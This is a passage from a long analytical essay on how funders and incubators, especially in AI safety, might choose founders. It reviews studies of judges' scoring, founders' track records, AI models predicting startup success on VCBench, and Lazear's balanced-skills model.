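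Admission raised the annual revenue of applicants near the cutoff by about $20,000 over the next three years, to more than double what rejected applicants earned. The gains came from applicants with high potential, and there was no clear benefit for weaker ones. A simple comparison of admitted and rejected applicants would have suggested a smaller effect.

The judges also had some skill at picking successful ventures. The applicant with the highest adjusted score later earned about $26,000 a year more than the one with the lowest, and adjusted scores still predicted revenue after the researchers controlled for participation. But the adjusted scores explained only 4.4% of the variation in revenue, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The raw averages that ValleE used to choose participants did not predict revenue. Each judge could tell better plans from worse ones among those they scored,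 but ValleE lost most of this information when it averaged scores from strict and generous judges.

Any program that splits applications among judges could make the same correction before deciding whom to admit. A small program could avoid the problem by having every judge score every applicant, as the American accelerator tried to do. But with about eight scores per judge, it is hard to tell a strict judge from one who happened to receive weak plans. ValleE's result also comes from a single cohort, and González-Uribe and Reyes warn that its judges had unusually deep business experience.

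Adjusted scores predicted revenue best for people who applied with only an idea, but the program raised revenue mainly for firms that already existed. An incubator for people with early ideas could therefore have successful alumni because it chose founders well, even if it did little to help them.

### Where scores predicted almost nothing

Nigeria's YouWiN! competition provides much more data, and its organizers took care over the judging. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, followed applicants from its first year, 2011, when nearly 24,000 people aged 40 or younger applied. The organizers offered the best 6,000 a four-day course in writing a business plan, and 4,517 people submitted one. Twenty trained judges who knew Nigerian business scored the anonymous plans on ten criteria, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each.

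The 1,200 winners received almost $50,000 each. The organizers chose 480 of them by score and drew the other 720 by lottery from the remaining semi-finalists. This left many applicants with good scores but no grant, so McKenzie and Sansone could test the scores separately among winners and non-winners.

Three years later, among applicants who had not won a grant, the judges' scores did not significantly predict whether they were running a business, how many people they employed, or their sales and profits. Winners with higher scores employed somewhat more staff, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation, and the link weakened after adjusting for the larger grants that higher scorers had received. The judges' separate mark for a plan's overall promise did not predict success in either group.

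One of the ten criteria, "ability to manage", did better. Among applicants without a grant, the judges' mark for it predicted all four outcomes, even after correcting for the number of criteria tested, though it mostly predicted who would have a business at all. Among grant winners it did not predict any of them, perhaps because the grant let weaker managers keep going.

McKenzie and Sansone tested several possible explanations for the judges' poor predictions. Adjusting for differences between judges did not improve the predictions, so the correction that worked at ValleE would not have helped here. The judges hadn't seen applicants' age or gender, both of which predicted success, but statistical models without that information still did better than the judges. The judges were also no better at spotting the worst plans than the best ones.

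The researchers also compared the judges with simple statistical models and machine learning. The simple models used a few facts that economists expected to matter, such as age, ability and type of business. The machine-learning methods could draw on 566 pieces of information. They fitted each model to 80% of the applicants and tested it on the other 20%.

For applicants without a grant, making the same guess for everyone about whether they would be running a business was right 58.8% of the time, and predictions from the judges' scores were no more accurate. Predictions from a short abstract reasoning test with shape puzzles were right 67.1% of the time. The best simple model was equally accurate, and the machine-learning methods were right between 60% and 66% of the time. More data and more advanced methods made little difference because the few facts economists had chosen already included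 most of the useful ones.

Funders care most about the very best ventures, and the judges found few of those either. The firms they scored highest included 13–16% of those that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, when picking at random would include 10%. The models' top picks typically included around 20%, and one machine-learning method's picks included a third of the top employers. Each test had only about 21 top firms, so the judges picked about three and the typical model about four, a difference that may be due to luck.

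### Panels that met the founders

Fafchamps and Woodruff (2014), in *Identifying Gazelles*, got more encouraging results from a competition they ran in Ghana for firms with two to 20 employees. Owners wrote a plan of six to eight pages, and 141 of them presented it to a panel of three or four judges, mostly consultants and successful business owners. Each had 15 minutes to present and 15 to answer questions.

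The judges often disagreed. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness, the typical gap between the most and least favorable judge was 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move a firm from clearly above average to clearly below it. Yet the firms that the panels ranked higher grew faster over the next two years, even after the researchers controlled for the owners' reasoning ability, schooling, management practices and other survey measures.

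The survey explained more of the growth than the judges did, and it was much cheaper. But the two together predicted growth better than the survey alone, so the judges had noticed something the survey didn't measure. This might be how an owner handled an objection or how well they knew their costs, but the comparison doesn't identify it.

### Why the studies disagree

| Program | What the judges saw | What researchers measured later | Did the judges predict it? |
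|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerator | Detailed questionnaire, then two group interviews | Closure, funding and valuation | Choices after interviews did better than choices on paper, but only the chosen startups had received help |
| ValleE, Colombia | Plan of up to two pages | Revenue over three years | Weakly, and only after correcting for generosity |
| YouWiN!, Nigeria | Anonymous plan of about 13,000 words | Survival, staff, sales and profits after three years | No, apart from a weak link with staff numbers among winners |
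| Ghana competition | Short plan and a 30-minute meeting | Growth over two years | Yes, but a survey explained more |

One difference is how established the ventures were. The Ghanaian firms had been running for nine years on average, according to McKenzie and Sansone, while 63% of the Nigerian applicants in their sample wanted to start something new. Judges have much more to examine when an owner has nine years of customers and accounts. But a venture's stage can't be the whole explanation, since ValleE's judges did best with applicants who had only an idea.

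Judges may also predict better when they meet the founders. They did better in Ghana and the United States, where they could ask questions, than in Nigeria, where they read anonymous documents. A long plan may even hide differences between founders who have all just taken the same course on writing one. No study here randomly assigned some judges to meet founders and others only to read, so the benefit of meeting them remains a guess.

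Range restriction probably made the Nigerian judges look worse than they were, because the people who passed the earlier selection round were unusually alike in some respects. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians have a university education, but 64% of those invited to the training course had one. Education did not predict success within that group, but it might well have among young Nigerians as a whole. The same could be true of other qualities the judges valued. But the judges still thought the plans differed greatly, and gave some of them single-digit scores out of 100.

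The results also depend on how researchers measure success. In Nigeria, technology firms tended to employ fewer people than other firms, so a judge who correctly spotted an excellent software company could look wrong if success was measured by jobs. The grants themselves made survival a poor measure for comparing winners, because nearly all of them survived. After three years, 94% of the winners were running a business, compared with 58% of the others.

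Evidence from richer countries is mixed too. McKenzie and Sansone cite several studies, including research by Scott and colleagues, that found experts' scores had some predictive power. But they also cite several investors and researchers who, after an initial screening, struggled to tell which ventures would succeed. Together, the studies suggest that experienced judges can do somewhat better than chance, especially when they meet the founder and someone adjusts the scores for each judge's strictness. The studies don't support treating a difference of a few points between two finalists as meaningful.

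### What carries over to nonprofits without revenue

Fafchamps and Woodruff draw on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when experts forecast well. The outcome has to be reasonably predictable, and the experts need long practice at that kind of judgment and quick, regular feedback on whether they were right. Business judges meet these conditions poorly, and judges of AI safety founders probably meet them even less well, because the field is young and there is no profit figure to check their scores against three years later.

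Later fundraising is a weak substitute for profit as a measure of an AI safety nonprofit's success, because these nonprofits raise money from a small number of funders, who talk to one another and may have read the same assessment of the founder. If high scorers raised more money, that could mean the judges were right, or only that other funders agreed with them. Startup valuations have some of the same weakness, since they are also investors' opinions, but a startup eventually has to find customers.

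Survival would be no better a measure, because an organization may still be open after a year only because it hasn't spent its first grant. A program would learn more by asking specialists who don't know the original scores to judge what each organization has produced. The specialists might also disagree, for the same reasons that founders are hard to judge, but the program would at least be able to see their disagreement.

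An investor wants the ventures that will do best, while a philanthropic funder wants those for which the money will make the most difference. An outstanding founder who could easily raise money elsewhere may be a great investment but a poor use of a grant. The evidence conflicts on whether judges can find the founders who would benefit most. At ValleE, the strongest applicants gained most from the program. In Nigeria, the grants helped high and low scorers about equally by the third year.

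Judges' tendencies to disagree and to favor people like themselves probably carry over to AI safety programs more readily than any particular estimate of their skill. Neither tendency depends on the venture having customers, and judges favored people like themselves most when the startup had none. An AI safety program that gives each application to only one reader therefore takes a large risk to save a little time. If that reader is strict, or has little in common with the applicant, a good founder could be rejected before anyone else reads the application.

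## What founders' records predict, and whether AI models can read them

A founder's age, past jobs and earlier companies are already known when they apply, whereas judges who score a business plan have to guess how it will turn out. Researchers have collected these facts for thousands of founders and compared them with how well the founders' companies did. More recently, they have given career histories to AI models and asked them to predict which founders would succeed.

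### Age and industry experience

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used administrative records of American firms, workers and owners to study founders' ages. The founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were 45 years old on average when they started, though popular stories about startups tend to feature founders in their twenties. The pattern was similar for technology companies and for companies in startup hubs. Founders who had already worked in their company's industry succeeded at much higher rates than those who hadn't.

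The average age alone doesn't show that a 45-year-old founder is more likely to succeed than a 30-year-old, because it also depends on how many people found companies at each age. The result for industry experience is more useful for choosing founders because it compares success rates. Industry experience may also partly explain the age result, since it takes years to gain.

Few people in AI safety have that kind of experience. Someone who wants to start a company that audits hospital software can work in that industry for 15 years first, but testing AI models for dangerous abilities is too new for anyone to have done it that long. The closest substitute is experience in a neighboring field, such as Ben's work on data security. Azoulay and colleagues' finding is about experience in the new company's own industry, so it is unclear how much Ben's should count.

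### Founders who have succeeded before

In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues followed 8,753 founders of companies that had raised venture capital. They counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for things like industry, year and the investors' experience, they estimated that founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of success, compared with 22% for founders whose previous company had failed and 21% for first-time founders.

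A program that gives applicants credit for having founded something, regardless of how it went, would therefore reward the wrong thing. Founders may still learn something from failure, because the gap between previously failed and first-time founders was a little wider when the researchers compared companies instead of individuals. Companies with a founder who had failed before succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 17% for those with only first-time founders.

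Gompers and colleagues also asked whether founders succeed repeatedly because they are skilled or because people expect them to. They split each founder's first result into timing and how the company did relative to others in the same industry that started in the same year. As an example of timing, 52% of computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985.

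Good timing in the first company was the best predictor of success in the next one. Founders who had picked a good industry and year tended to do so again, which suggests that timing is partly a skill. But these founders also did better than their industry peers the second time. Gompers and colleagues think reputation helps explain this, because good engineers, suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to someone with a successful record. Their support makes the founder more likely to succeed, even if the first success owed a lot to luck.

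Backing from an experienced venture firm raised a first-time founder's chance of success from 14% to 21%, but it made almost no difference for founders who had succeeded before. They may have needed less help because they were better founders, or because their reputation already gave them access to people and resources. The researchers could not quantify how much reputation contributes.

The study also includes only founders who raised venture capital, so it leaves out people whose first company failed and who couldn't persuade an investor to back them again. The 22% figure therefore probably overstates the chances that failed founders in general would succeed with another company.

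Reputation could matter even more in AI safety, which has few major funders and few experienced staff. If a funder gives a well-known founder $20 million, that founder may hire the best people and do well. This would not show that the founder was a better choice than a newcomer, because no newcomer would have received the same funding.

Good timing may also mean something different for safety organizations. A commercial founder with good timing enters a market just as customers start to buy, but the founder of a safety organization may need to start years before anyone will pay, so that the work is ready when the danger arrives.

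### Who benefits from which program

A founder's background also affects how much they gain from a program. In *Founders’ Pre-Entry Knowledge and the Heterogeneous Returns to Accelerator Participation*, Melody Chang and Valentina Assenova tested whether accelerators help inexperienced founders most, by filling gaps in their knowledge, or experienced founders most, because they can make better use of advice. They used data on 6,723 startups and about 280 accelerators in 147 countries, and measured founders' knowledge by their education, work experience and previous companies.

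The second possibility fit the data better. One year after joining, companies with highly knowledgeable founders had increased their revenue by 188% on average, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. That was four times the growth at companies whose founders knew less. Employment growth was twelve times as high, though this ratio can exaggerate a small difference. If the companies with less knowledgeable founders added one employee for every ten companies, twelve times as many would be only about one employee per company.

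Assenova and Chang, in *When Knowledge Amplifies Advantage*, also report that experienced founders gained more from specialized programs with flexible mentoring, while novices gained modestly from programs with a set curriculum and broad content. Constellation's residency resembles the flexible kind, so this evidence suggests that its first-time founders may need more teaching than it provides.

An incubator that wants to make the most difference should therefore choose founders who suit its program, even if others have better records. The findings apply less well to direct recruitment, because the startups in the sample had all applied to accelerators (USC Marshall, *Do Startup Accelerators Benefit All Founders Equally?*, 2026), and the senior people Coefficient Giving tries to headhunt might never apply to one.

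### Personality

A trait can make people more likely to start an organization without making them better at running it. Suppose bold people are three times as likely as cautious people to found something, but both kinds of founder succeed equally often. Bold people would then be overrepresented among successful founders. A program that took boldness as a sign of talent would turn away cautious applicants who were just as likely to succeed.

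Willingness to take risks seems to predict who wants to start a business, but not how well the business does. The management researchers Hao Zhao, Scott Seibert and G. T. Lumpkin found this in 2010 when they combined the results of many earlier studies. They also found that conscientiousness and openness to new experiences went with both wanting to start a business and doing well. A 2006 review by Zhao and Seibert compared entrepreneurs with managers and found that entrepreneurs tended to be more conscientious and open, and less anxious and agreeable. This comparison can help explain who becomes a founder, but it can't show which founders succeed.

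Paul McCarthy and colleagues used software in a 2023 study to infer people's personalities from their Twitter posts. Founders of successful startups came across as more adventurous and energetic than employees, and less modest. Some of these traits may not predict success, because unsuccessful founders may share them. Being a founder may also change how people post, since founders use social media to attract customers and investors.

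This bears on Ryan Kidd's worry that AI safety attracts risk-averse people. Risk aversion could explain why so few people in the field start organizations, but it is a poor reason to rate a cautious person lower once they have decided to start one.

### Asking AI models to predict founders' success

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can predict a founder's success from their career history. It contains 9,000 profiles, mostly of people who founded American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's industry, degrees, jobs and any earlier companies they sold or took public. The researchers anonymized the profiles by removing names, locations and dates. They also replaced each university with its place in a world ranking and gave only a rough length for each job, such as two to three years.

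A founder counts as successful if their company sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. They count as unsuccessful if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then did not sell, go public or raise substantial further funding within eight years.

Chen and colleagues gave the profiles to nine language models and measured two things. *Precision* is the share of the founders a model picks who turn out to be successful. *Recall* is the share of all successful founders whom the model picks. The researchers combined them into a single score, called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision because investors lose money on bad picks:

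F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

GPT-4o did best, with a score of 0.25. The table shows how differently four of the models behaved.

| Model | Founders picked, out of 9,000 | Successful founders found, out of 810 | Precision in the test | Precision if 1.9% of founders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 450 | 131 | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | About 65 | 35 | 54% | 19% |
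| DeepSeek-V3 | About 40 | 24 | 59% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 4,440 | 560 | 13% | 3% |

The last column matters because successful founders make up 9% of the profiles in VCBench but only about 1.9% of comparable founders in reality. GPT-4o picked 16% of the successful founders in VCBench and 4% of the unsuccessful ones. At those rates, among 9,000 typical founders, it would pick about 28 of the 171 who would succeed, along with about 344 who would fail.

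A program needs to know its base rate to judge whether a model's picks are any good. *PHBench* (2026), a similar test that uses data from product launches, gave the models the base rate. Within 18 months, 0.78% of the launches had led to a Series A, usually a startup's first large investment round. Nobody could give a model the equivalent figure for AI safety, because nobody knows what share of applicants would build an organization that reduces risk.

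### Did the models beat investors?

Chen and colleagues report that 3.2% of the startups chosen by the accelerator Y Combinator succeeded by the same definition, as did 5.6% of those chosen by leading venture firms. They conclude that several models outperform human experts. After the adjustment for the real base rate, GPT-4o would still be ahead of both Y Combinator and the venture firms, at about 7%.

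But the models had an easier task than investors, because they could pick anyone in the dataset. Investors can only back founders who approach them and accept their offer, and they often compete with other investors for the same founders. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The study's definitions also leave out founders whose companies did moderately well. A company that sold for $200 million, for example, is neither a success nor a failure, so its founder shouldn't be in the dataset. Investors meet many such founders, whose résumés probably resemble those of the most successful ones. In practice, a model would mistakenly pick some of them, which would lower its precision.

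### When a model recognizes the founder

A model that recognizes a founder can recall what happened to the company instead of predicting it. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a short job history that described roles at a consumer genomics company and a startup that made equipment for analyzing DNA, but named no people or companies. With web search, o3 identified the founder in under two minutes.

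The researchers then tested their anonymization on 300 successful founders. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% of the founders when the profiles hid little more than their names, and 15% when it was given the final anonymized profiles. For DeepSeek-R1, which had no web access, the rate fell from 17% to about 1%. In smaller trials, models were about a third as likely to identify unsuccessful founders as successful ones. Even faint recognition of a founder could therefore help a model guess that the person succeeded.

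Weaker anonymization also made the models look better at prediction. GPT-4o's precision rose from 29% to 46%, and o3 found 21% of the successful founders instead of 7%. The less anonymized profiles contained more useful detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of the improvement came from the models recognizing the founders.

Removing names may not be enough. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that masking removes some cues but leaves subtler kinds of memorization in place. A model that can't identify a founder may still use information about which industries boomed in the 2010s, which an investor in 2012 did not have. The paper's measure of memorization in Llama 3.3 70B fell almost to zero for events in the year after the model's training data ended. The safest test is to have a model predict outcomes that haven't happened yet.

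Testing a model fairly on existing AI safety founders would be very hard because the field is small. A line such as "left a large AI company to start a nonprofit that tests new models" could describe only a handful of people. If a model correctly picked the founders of METR or Redwood Research, that would show only that its training data included information about them.

### How much a career history contains

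A simple rule did about as well as GPT-4o. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) tested a rule that predicted success for every founder in VCBench who had previously sold a company or taken one public, and failure for everyone else. On a sample of 900 founders, this rule scored 0.29. A statistical model using 28 facts about each founder's career scored 0.30.

The rule's weakness is that 68 of the 81 successful founders in the same sample (84%) had no earlier exit. Ihlamur found almost nothing in their records that distinguished them from founders who failed. On the private half of the VCBench dataset, his full model found only 73 of 405 successful founders and wrongly picked 151 unsuccessful ones.

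Ihlamur also had a language model read the written profiles and rate qualities such as depth of expertise and signs of conviction. Its ratings added nothing, because the text in VCBench was generated from the same career data. A founder's own writing might contain information that the career data lacks.

Ihlamur concludes that there is little more to learn from career histories. That may be too strong, since the best system on the VCBench leaderboard has scored 0.37. But it fits what McKenzie and Sansone found in Nigeria, where machine learning using hundreds of facts predicted no better than a simple approach using a few well-chosen ones. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) also describes a simple model that runs on a laptop in under two minutes and scores 0.246, almost the same as GPT-4o.

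The two simple models give conflicting evidence on the value of attending a prestigious university. In the second, attending a highly ranked university was among the facts that contributed most to the predictions. Ihlamur found that the unsuccessful founders his model picked had attended more prestigious universities, on average, than the successful founders it picked. He thinks prestige helps only when the degree is relevant to the company. Programs should be wary of favoring founders just because they attended a famous university.

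Ana and Ben would both fail Ihlamur's rule because neither has sold a company. Almost anyone who has spent their career in research, government or nonprofits would also fail it.

### Giving models more to read

Career histories leave out the idea, the market and the rest of the team. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents information about all three. The agents collected facts about a startup, wrote arguments for and against investing, criticized and revised the arguments, and scored the ones that remained. The researchers tested the system on 259 startups that five venture funds had considered in 2021. A quarter of these startups went on to raise a Series A or later round.

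On the 130 startups that the researchers had not used to tune the system, its ranking scored 0.24, while a random ranking would score about 0.25. Bae and colleagues say the system matched the precision of human investors. But the investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, two of which succeeded, and six is far too small a sample to measure their skill.

Another experiment had much better results, and the models could not have recalled the outcomes. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers and asked three investors with MBAs to rank all the projects.

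The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of the pairs in the right order. Its ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final ranking, while the humans' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining human and model forecasts did not beat the best model alone.

This is good evidence that AI models can judge some ventures better than experienced people can. But it comes from only 30 projects, and the outcome was unusually easy to link to what the models read, because Kickstarter backers decide whether to pay largely from a project's public page. An AI safety organization's results depend much more on things its founders haven't done yet, such as hiring a team and dropping a plan that doesn't work.

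### Should models review applications?

People who run AI safety fellowships are reportedly skeptical of letting AI models review CVs, though some use them to reject obvious mismatches. Software can screen out irrelevant applications, as Coefficient Giving's does for Project Tailwind, without predicting who would be a good founder. Ranking the remaining applicants by their CVs requires that prediction, and the VCBench results are a good reason for programs to hesitate before using AI models to make it.

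The same results should make programs hesitate to let humans rank CVs. If successful and unsuccessful founders have similar career histories, a tired reader with six minutes per application is unlikely to tell them apart either. Models more capable than the ones in these studies are now available and may get more out of a detailed plan or a work sample, but they will still struggle with a page of job titles.

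A program that uses one model to read every application applies the same biases to every applicant. A panel of people lowers this risk because judges disagree, so an applicant whom one judge dislikes may win over another. If many programs use the same model, they may all reject the same founders. A model that has read about some of the applicants might also favor the famous ones.

Programs could test whether a model helps, without letting it reject anyone, by having it score every application now and hiding the scores from staff. A few years later, they could compare the scores with specialists' assessments of what the applicants achieved. This would share the best feature of the Kickstarter experiment, which is that the predictions are made before the results exist. Several programs would have to pool their data to have enough founders to compare.

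### Growth is a different goal

The data on founders mostly measure growth, funding or the sale of a company. If a startup began by making AI agents safer, switched to making them better at sales, and was sold for $600 million, VCBench would count its founder as a success. It would count a founder as a failure if their six-person company closed after its tests led an AI developer to delay a dangerous model.

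Measures of success that are available sooner can be even further from impact. In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) tries to predict which Y Combinator startups will stand out within three months. His measure of success combines early revenue and similar signs of demand with how often Google results mention a startup's website. Only 11 of the 196 startups had disclosed how their business was doing, so most scores came from the mentions alone. Using mentions from before the application deadline, he correctly identified 14 of the top 20, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because mentions were also part of the success measure. The method missed five startups with strong early results, all of which sold to narrow groups of businesses. It could also miss an organization that develops ways to verify AI treaties, which would serve a similarly narrow group.

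Even in programs meant to do good, ventures may succeed as businesses without producing more social benefit. *Paradoxes of accelerator programs and new venture performance* (2023) reports that taking part in an accelerator made ventures more innovative but had mixed effects on their social performance.

Founders' records are probably most useful for judging the skills that safety organizations need as much as other organizations do, such as hiring, managing and raising money. Ben built a team at a hospital, which is decent evidence that he could build another. To judge whether he would choose the right problem for it to work on, a funder would have to question him about his plan and see how he responds when someone finds a flaw in it.

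## Technical depth or management skill

Ana is much better at research than at running a team, and the reverse is true of Ben. A program that can't find someone good at both has to decide which weakness an organization can survive. Economists have a simple model of who should become a founder and have tested it on thousands of careers, while people in AI safety have argued about the same choice mostly from examples.

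### Why founders need balanced skills

In *Entrepreneurship*, Lazear (2003) argues that founders need to be competent at many things but don't have to excel at any of them. His main reason is that founders can hire specialists, but must know enough about each job to tell a good applicant from a bad one.

In his model, each person has two skills, x1 and x2, measured by what they could earn from each. A specialist uses only the better skill, while a founder can do no better than the weaker one allows:

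specialist's income = max(x1, x2)

founder's income = λ × min(x1, x2)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the market value of founding. People gain from founding only if λ times their weaker skill is greater than their stronger skill, so λ must be above 1 for anyone to found an organization. The table applies the model to Ana, Ben and Cara, an invented all-rounder, with λ = 1.5.

| Person | Research skill | Management skill | Income as a specialist | Income as a founder |
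|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Cara would be the least valuable employee of the three, but she is the only one who should found an organization. Getting even better at research would not make Ana a better founder. She would have to raise her management score from 2 to almost 7 before founding became a better choice than research. Ben would only need to raise his research score from 3 to a little over 5.

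Ana and Ben could also team up. If she did the research and he managed, they would have skills of 10 and 8 and would produce 1.5 × 8 = 12, compared with Cara's 9. But partners spend time explaining things to each other and settling disagreements. If that reduced their output by 2, they would produce 10, still slightly more than Cara.

Ana and Ben would also give up much more than Cara would. They could earn 18 between them as specialists, so founding together would leave them 8 worse off, while Cara would gain 3. With the same cost of working together, λ would have to reach 2.5 for the pair to break even.

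A funder that cares only about AI safety would calculate this differently. Ben works at a hospital, so the field loses nothing when he leaves. If Ana already does useful safety research, the field loses her 10 and gains 10 from the new organization. The field would gain overall if working together reduced their output by less than 2. A partnership of specialists is therefore easier to justify when one of them comes from outside the field.

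Lazear's model has no co-founders, and this extension assumes that Ana and Ben choose each other well. Ana scores 2 in management, so she may struggle to tell a good manager from a confident one. She still has to judge Ben, even though she no longer has to judge every manager she hires. We can't tell from the model whether mixed teams do better in practice.

Two of Lazear's other results matter for AI safety. One is that requiring another, unrelated skill can only reduce the number of people who should become founders. Suppose a founder also needs good judgment about which safety problems matter, and Cara scores 3 on this. Her income as a founder would fall to 4.5, so she should keep her job.

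The supply of founders also depends on whether people who have one of the necessary skills tend to have the others. Lazear argues that someone who can understand complicated insurance policies can probably also keep accounts, which is why many insurance agents run their own agencies. Great artists are less likely to be good at business, so he expects most of them to need someone else to manage them. AI safety will be more like art than insurance if talent for safety research and talent for management rarely go together.

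### What careers show

Lazear tested the model on the job histories of about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school. When people had held fewer than three roles, 3% of the jobs they took next were at businesses they had helped to found, compared with 29% when they had held more than 16. The link remained after Lazear adjusted for years of experience. Graduates who had taken a wider range of courses were also more likely to become founders.

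Founders may report more roles simply because founding involves many kinds of work. They listed 2.4 roles per founding job on average, compared with 1.2 for other jobs. When Lazear counted every founding job as a single role, the link between number of roles and founding was about half as strong but still clear. He also found that roles people held before a job predicted founding more than four times as strongly as roles they held afterwards. He took this as evidence that varied work prepares people to become founders.

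Silva (2006), in *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur*, challenged this interpretation using the careers of Italian heads of household. Across different people, each additional role was associated with a 2.5-point increase in the chance that someone's next job would be as an entrepreneur. But within the same person's career, taking on more roles made no difference. The maximum number of roles a person ever held predicted entrepreneurship, while the number they had held so far did not. Silva concluded that versatility, if it matters, is innate.

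Who is right hardly matters for choosing founders, because a varied career would be a sign of versatility whether it created that versatility or only revealed it. It matters a lot for training, because if Silva is right, a program could not turn Ana into a founder by giving her six months in finance and six in recruitment.

Silva's test has weaknesses, though. He counted self-employed people with no staff as entrepreneurs, and Lazear's argument about judging specialists hardly applies to them. Orazem, Jolly and Yu (2015), in *Once an entrepreneur, always an entrepreneur?*, also point out that Lazear's model includes an unobserved talent for founding, which could lead people both to take on many roles and to start businesses. Silva's results don't rule that out. In Orazem, Jolly and Yu's survey of more than 5,000 Iowa State University graduates, people who had specialized as students could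 still become founders, but they were more likely to do so if they first took a variety of jobs.

Some people may also change jobs often because they get bored. Åstebro and Thompson (2009), in *Entrepreneurs*, used income to compare this explanation with Lazear's. If varied work builds skills that founders need, founders with varied careers should earn more. If they just like variety, they should earn less, because they give up money to do what they enjoy.

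In a survey of 830 Canadian inventors and 300 other Canadians, people who had worked in more professions or industries were more likely to have owned a business, as both explanations predict. But business owners who had changed profession five or more times had household incomes 11% lower than comparable owners who had stayed in one. This fits a taste for variety better than it fits Lazear's theory. However, the survey didn't record the order of events, so some people may have changed professions after a business failed.

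Income is a poor measure of success for the founder of a nonprofit, who may have accepted low pay on purpose. Åstebro and Thompson's finding is still a reason to read CVs carefully, because five jobs in eight years could mean that someone learned five parts of running an organization, or that they leave when the work gets dull. A selector should ask what the applicant took on in each job and why they left.

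Cho and Orazem (2014), in *Are nonprofit entrepreneurs also Jacks-of-all-trades?*, tested Lazear's theory on nonprofits with the same Iowa State survey. Of 5,416 graduates, 140 had started a nonprofit. Each additional occupation raised the chance of starting a nonprofit by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for a business. Because nonprofit founders were rare, even a 0.2-point increase would matter, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Nonprofit founders were clearly more likely to have also started a business (45%, compared with 15% of the other graduates). This overlap is mildly encouraging for programs that recruit business founders.

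These studies mostly tested who becomes a founder, and none tested whether founders with balanced skills build better organizations. Like willingness to take risks, balanced skills may not predict who will be a good founder.

### Bringing in a manager later

If an organization can hire a good manager once it has grown, a program could choose Ana for her research and put less weight on her management skill. Evidence from venture capital can help test this idea, because investors sometimes replace founders with experienced executives.

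*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) studied 11,929 American startups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. Those that did were less likely to go public or be sold. This doesn't show that replacing founders is harmful, because investors may step in when a company is already in trouble, and a struggling company will find it harder to attract a good executive.

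To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. These changes were unrelated to how any particular startup was doing. Startups replaced fewer founders when a state enforced the agreements more strictly, because good executives found it harder to change jobs, and more when a state relaxed enforcement. Using only the replacements that the laws made easier or harder, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder raised the chance of a public offering or an attractive sale. Replacement helped most when the founder had held a top executive job, and it seemed to help more when the founder then left the company.

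The laws may have affected startups in other ways, for instance by making it easier or harder to hire engineers from competitors. The benefit may also be uneven. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that, among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster.

Losing a founder can also harm a startup. Startups that lose a founding team member to an early death tend to stay smaller and less productive and are more likely to close, especially if the team was small. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that a founder's departure affects staff retention more in older and larger startups, where employees have had longer to adapt to working with that founder. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business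 When the Founder Leaves*, a researcher advises investors not to treat replacement as "an automatic lever" and to discuss the company's future with its founders, who may be the best allies for making big changes.

On balance, this is decent evidence that someone other than the founder can do the managing, and that founders who can't manage should eventually give up the job. But replacing founders was possible because venture investors usually have board seats and contractual rights that let them remove a founder, and funders of AI safety nonprofits lack both. A nonprofit founder may have picked the board, and a funder's main threat is to withdraw funding, which would hurt everyone who works there.

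AI safety is also short of suitable managers. Ewens and Marx's method works because startups replace fewer founders when outside executives are hard to hire. The people who run AI safety training programs say such executives are always hard to hire in their field.

The study also doesn't support starting with a manager and adding technical judgment later, because investors bring in managers after someone has worked out what the company should make.

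### The argument between Kidd and Habryka

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little credit to people who build organizations. Researchers often get more status, higher pay, and better access to offices and advisers, so people who could have founded organizations do research instead or leave the field. Kidd acknowledged that co-running such an organization gives him a conflict of interest.

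Kidd also worried that the field was growing too slowly. He wrote that the number of AI safety researchers was growing by about 25% a year, while applications from people who wanted to mentor at MATS were growing by 50%. At 25% a year, the field would grow sixfold in eight years. Kidd wanted it to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, and thought this would take many more founders and training programs.

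In Lazear's terms, Kidd thinks λ is too low in AI safety. He also thinks the field repels people like Ben, which would make it resemble art. If he is right on both counts, the field should reward founders more and recruit people with a different temperament.

However, raising λ has the drawback that the additional founders it attracts have more lopsided skills. When λ is 1.5, people gain from founding only if their weaker skill is at least two-thirds as strong as their better one. If more status and money raised λ to 3, a third would be enough, and Ben would found an organization alone despite his score of 3 for research.

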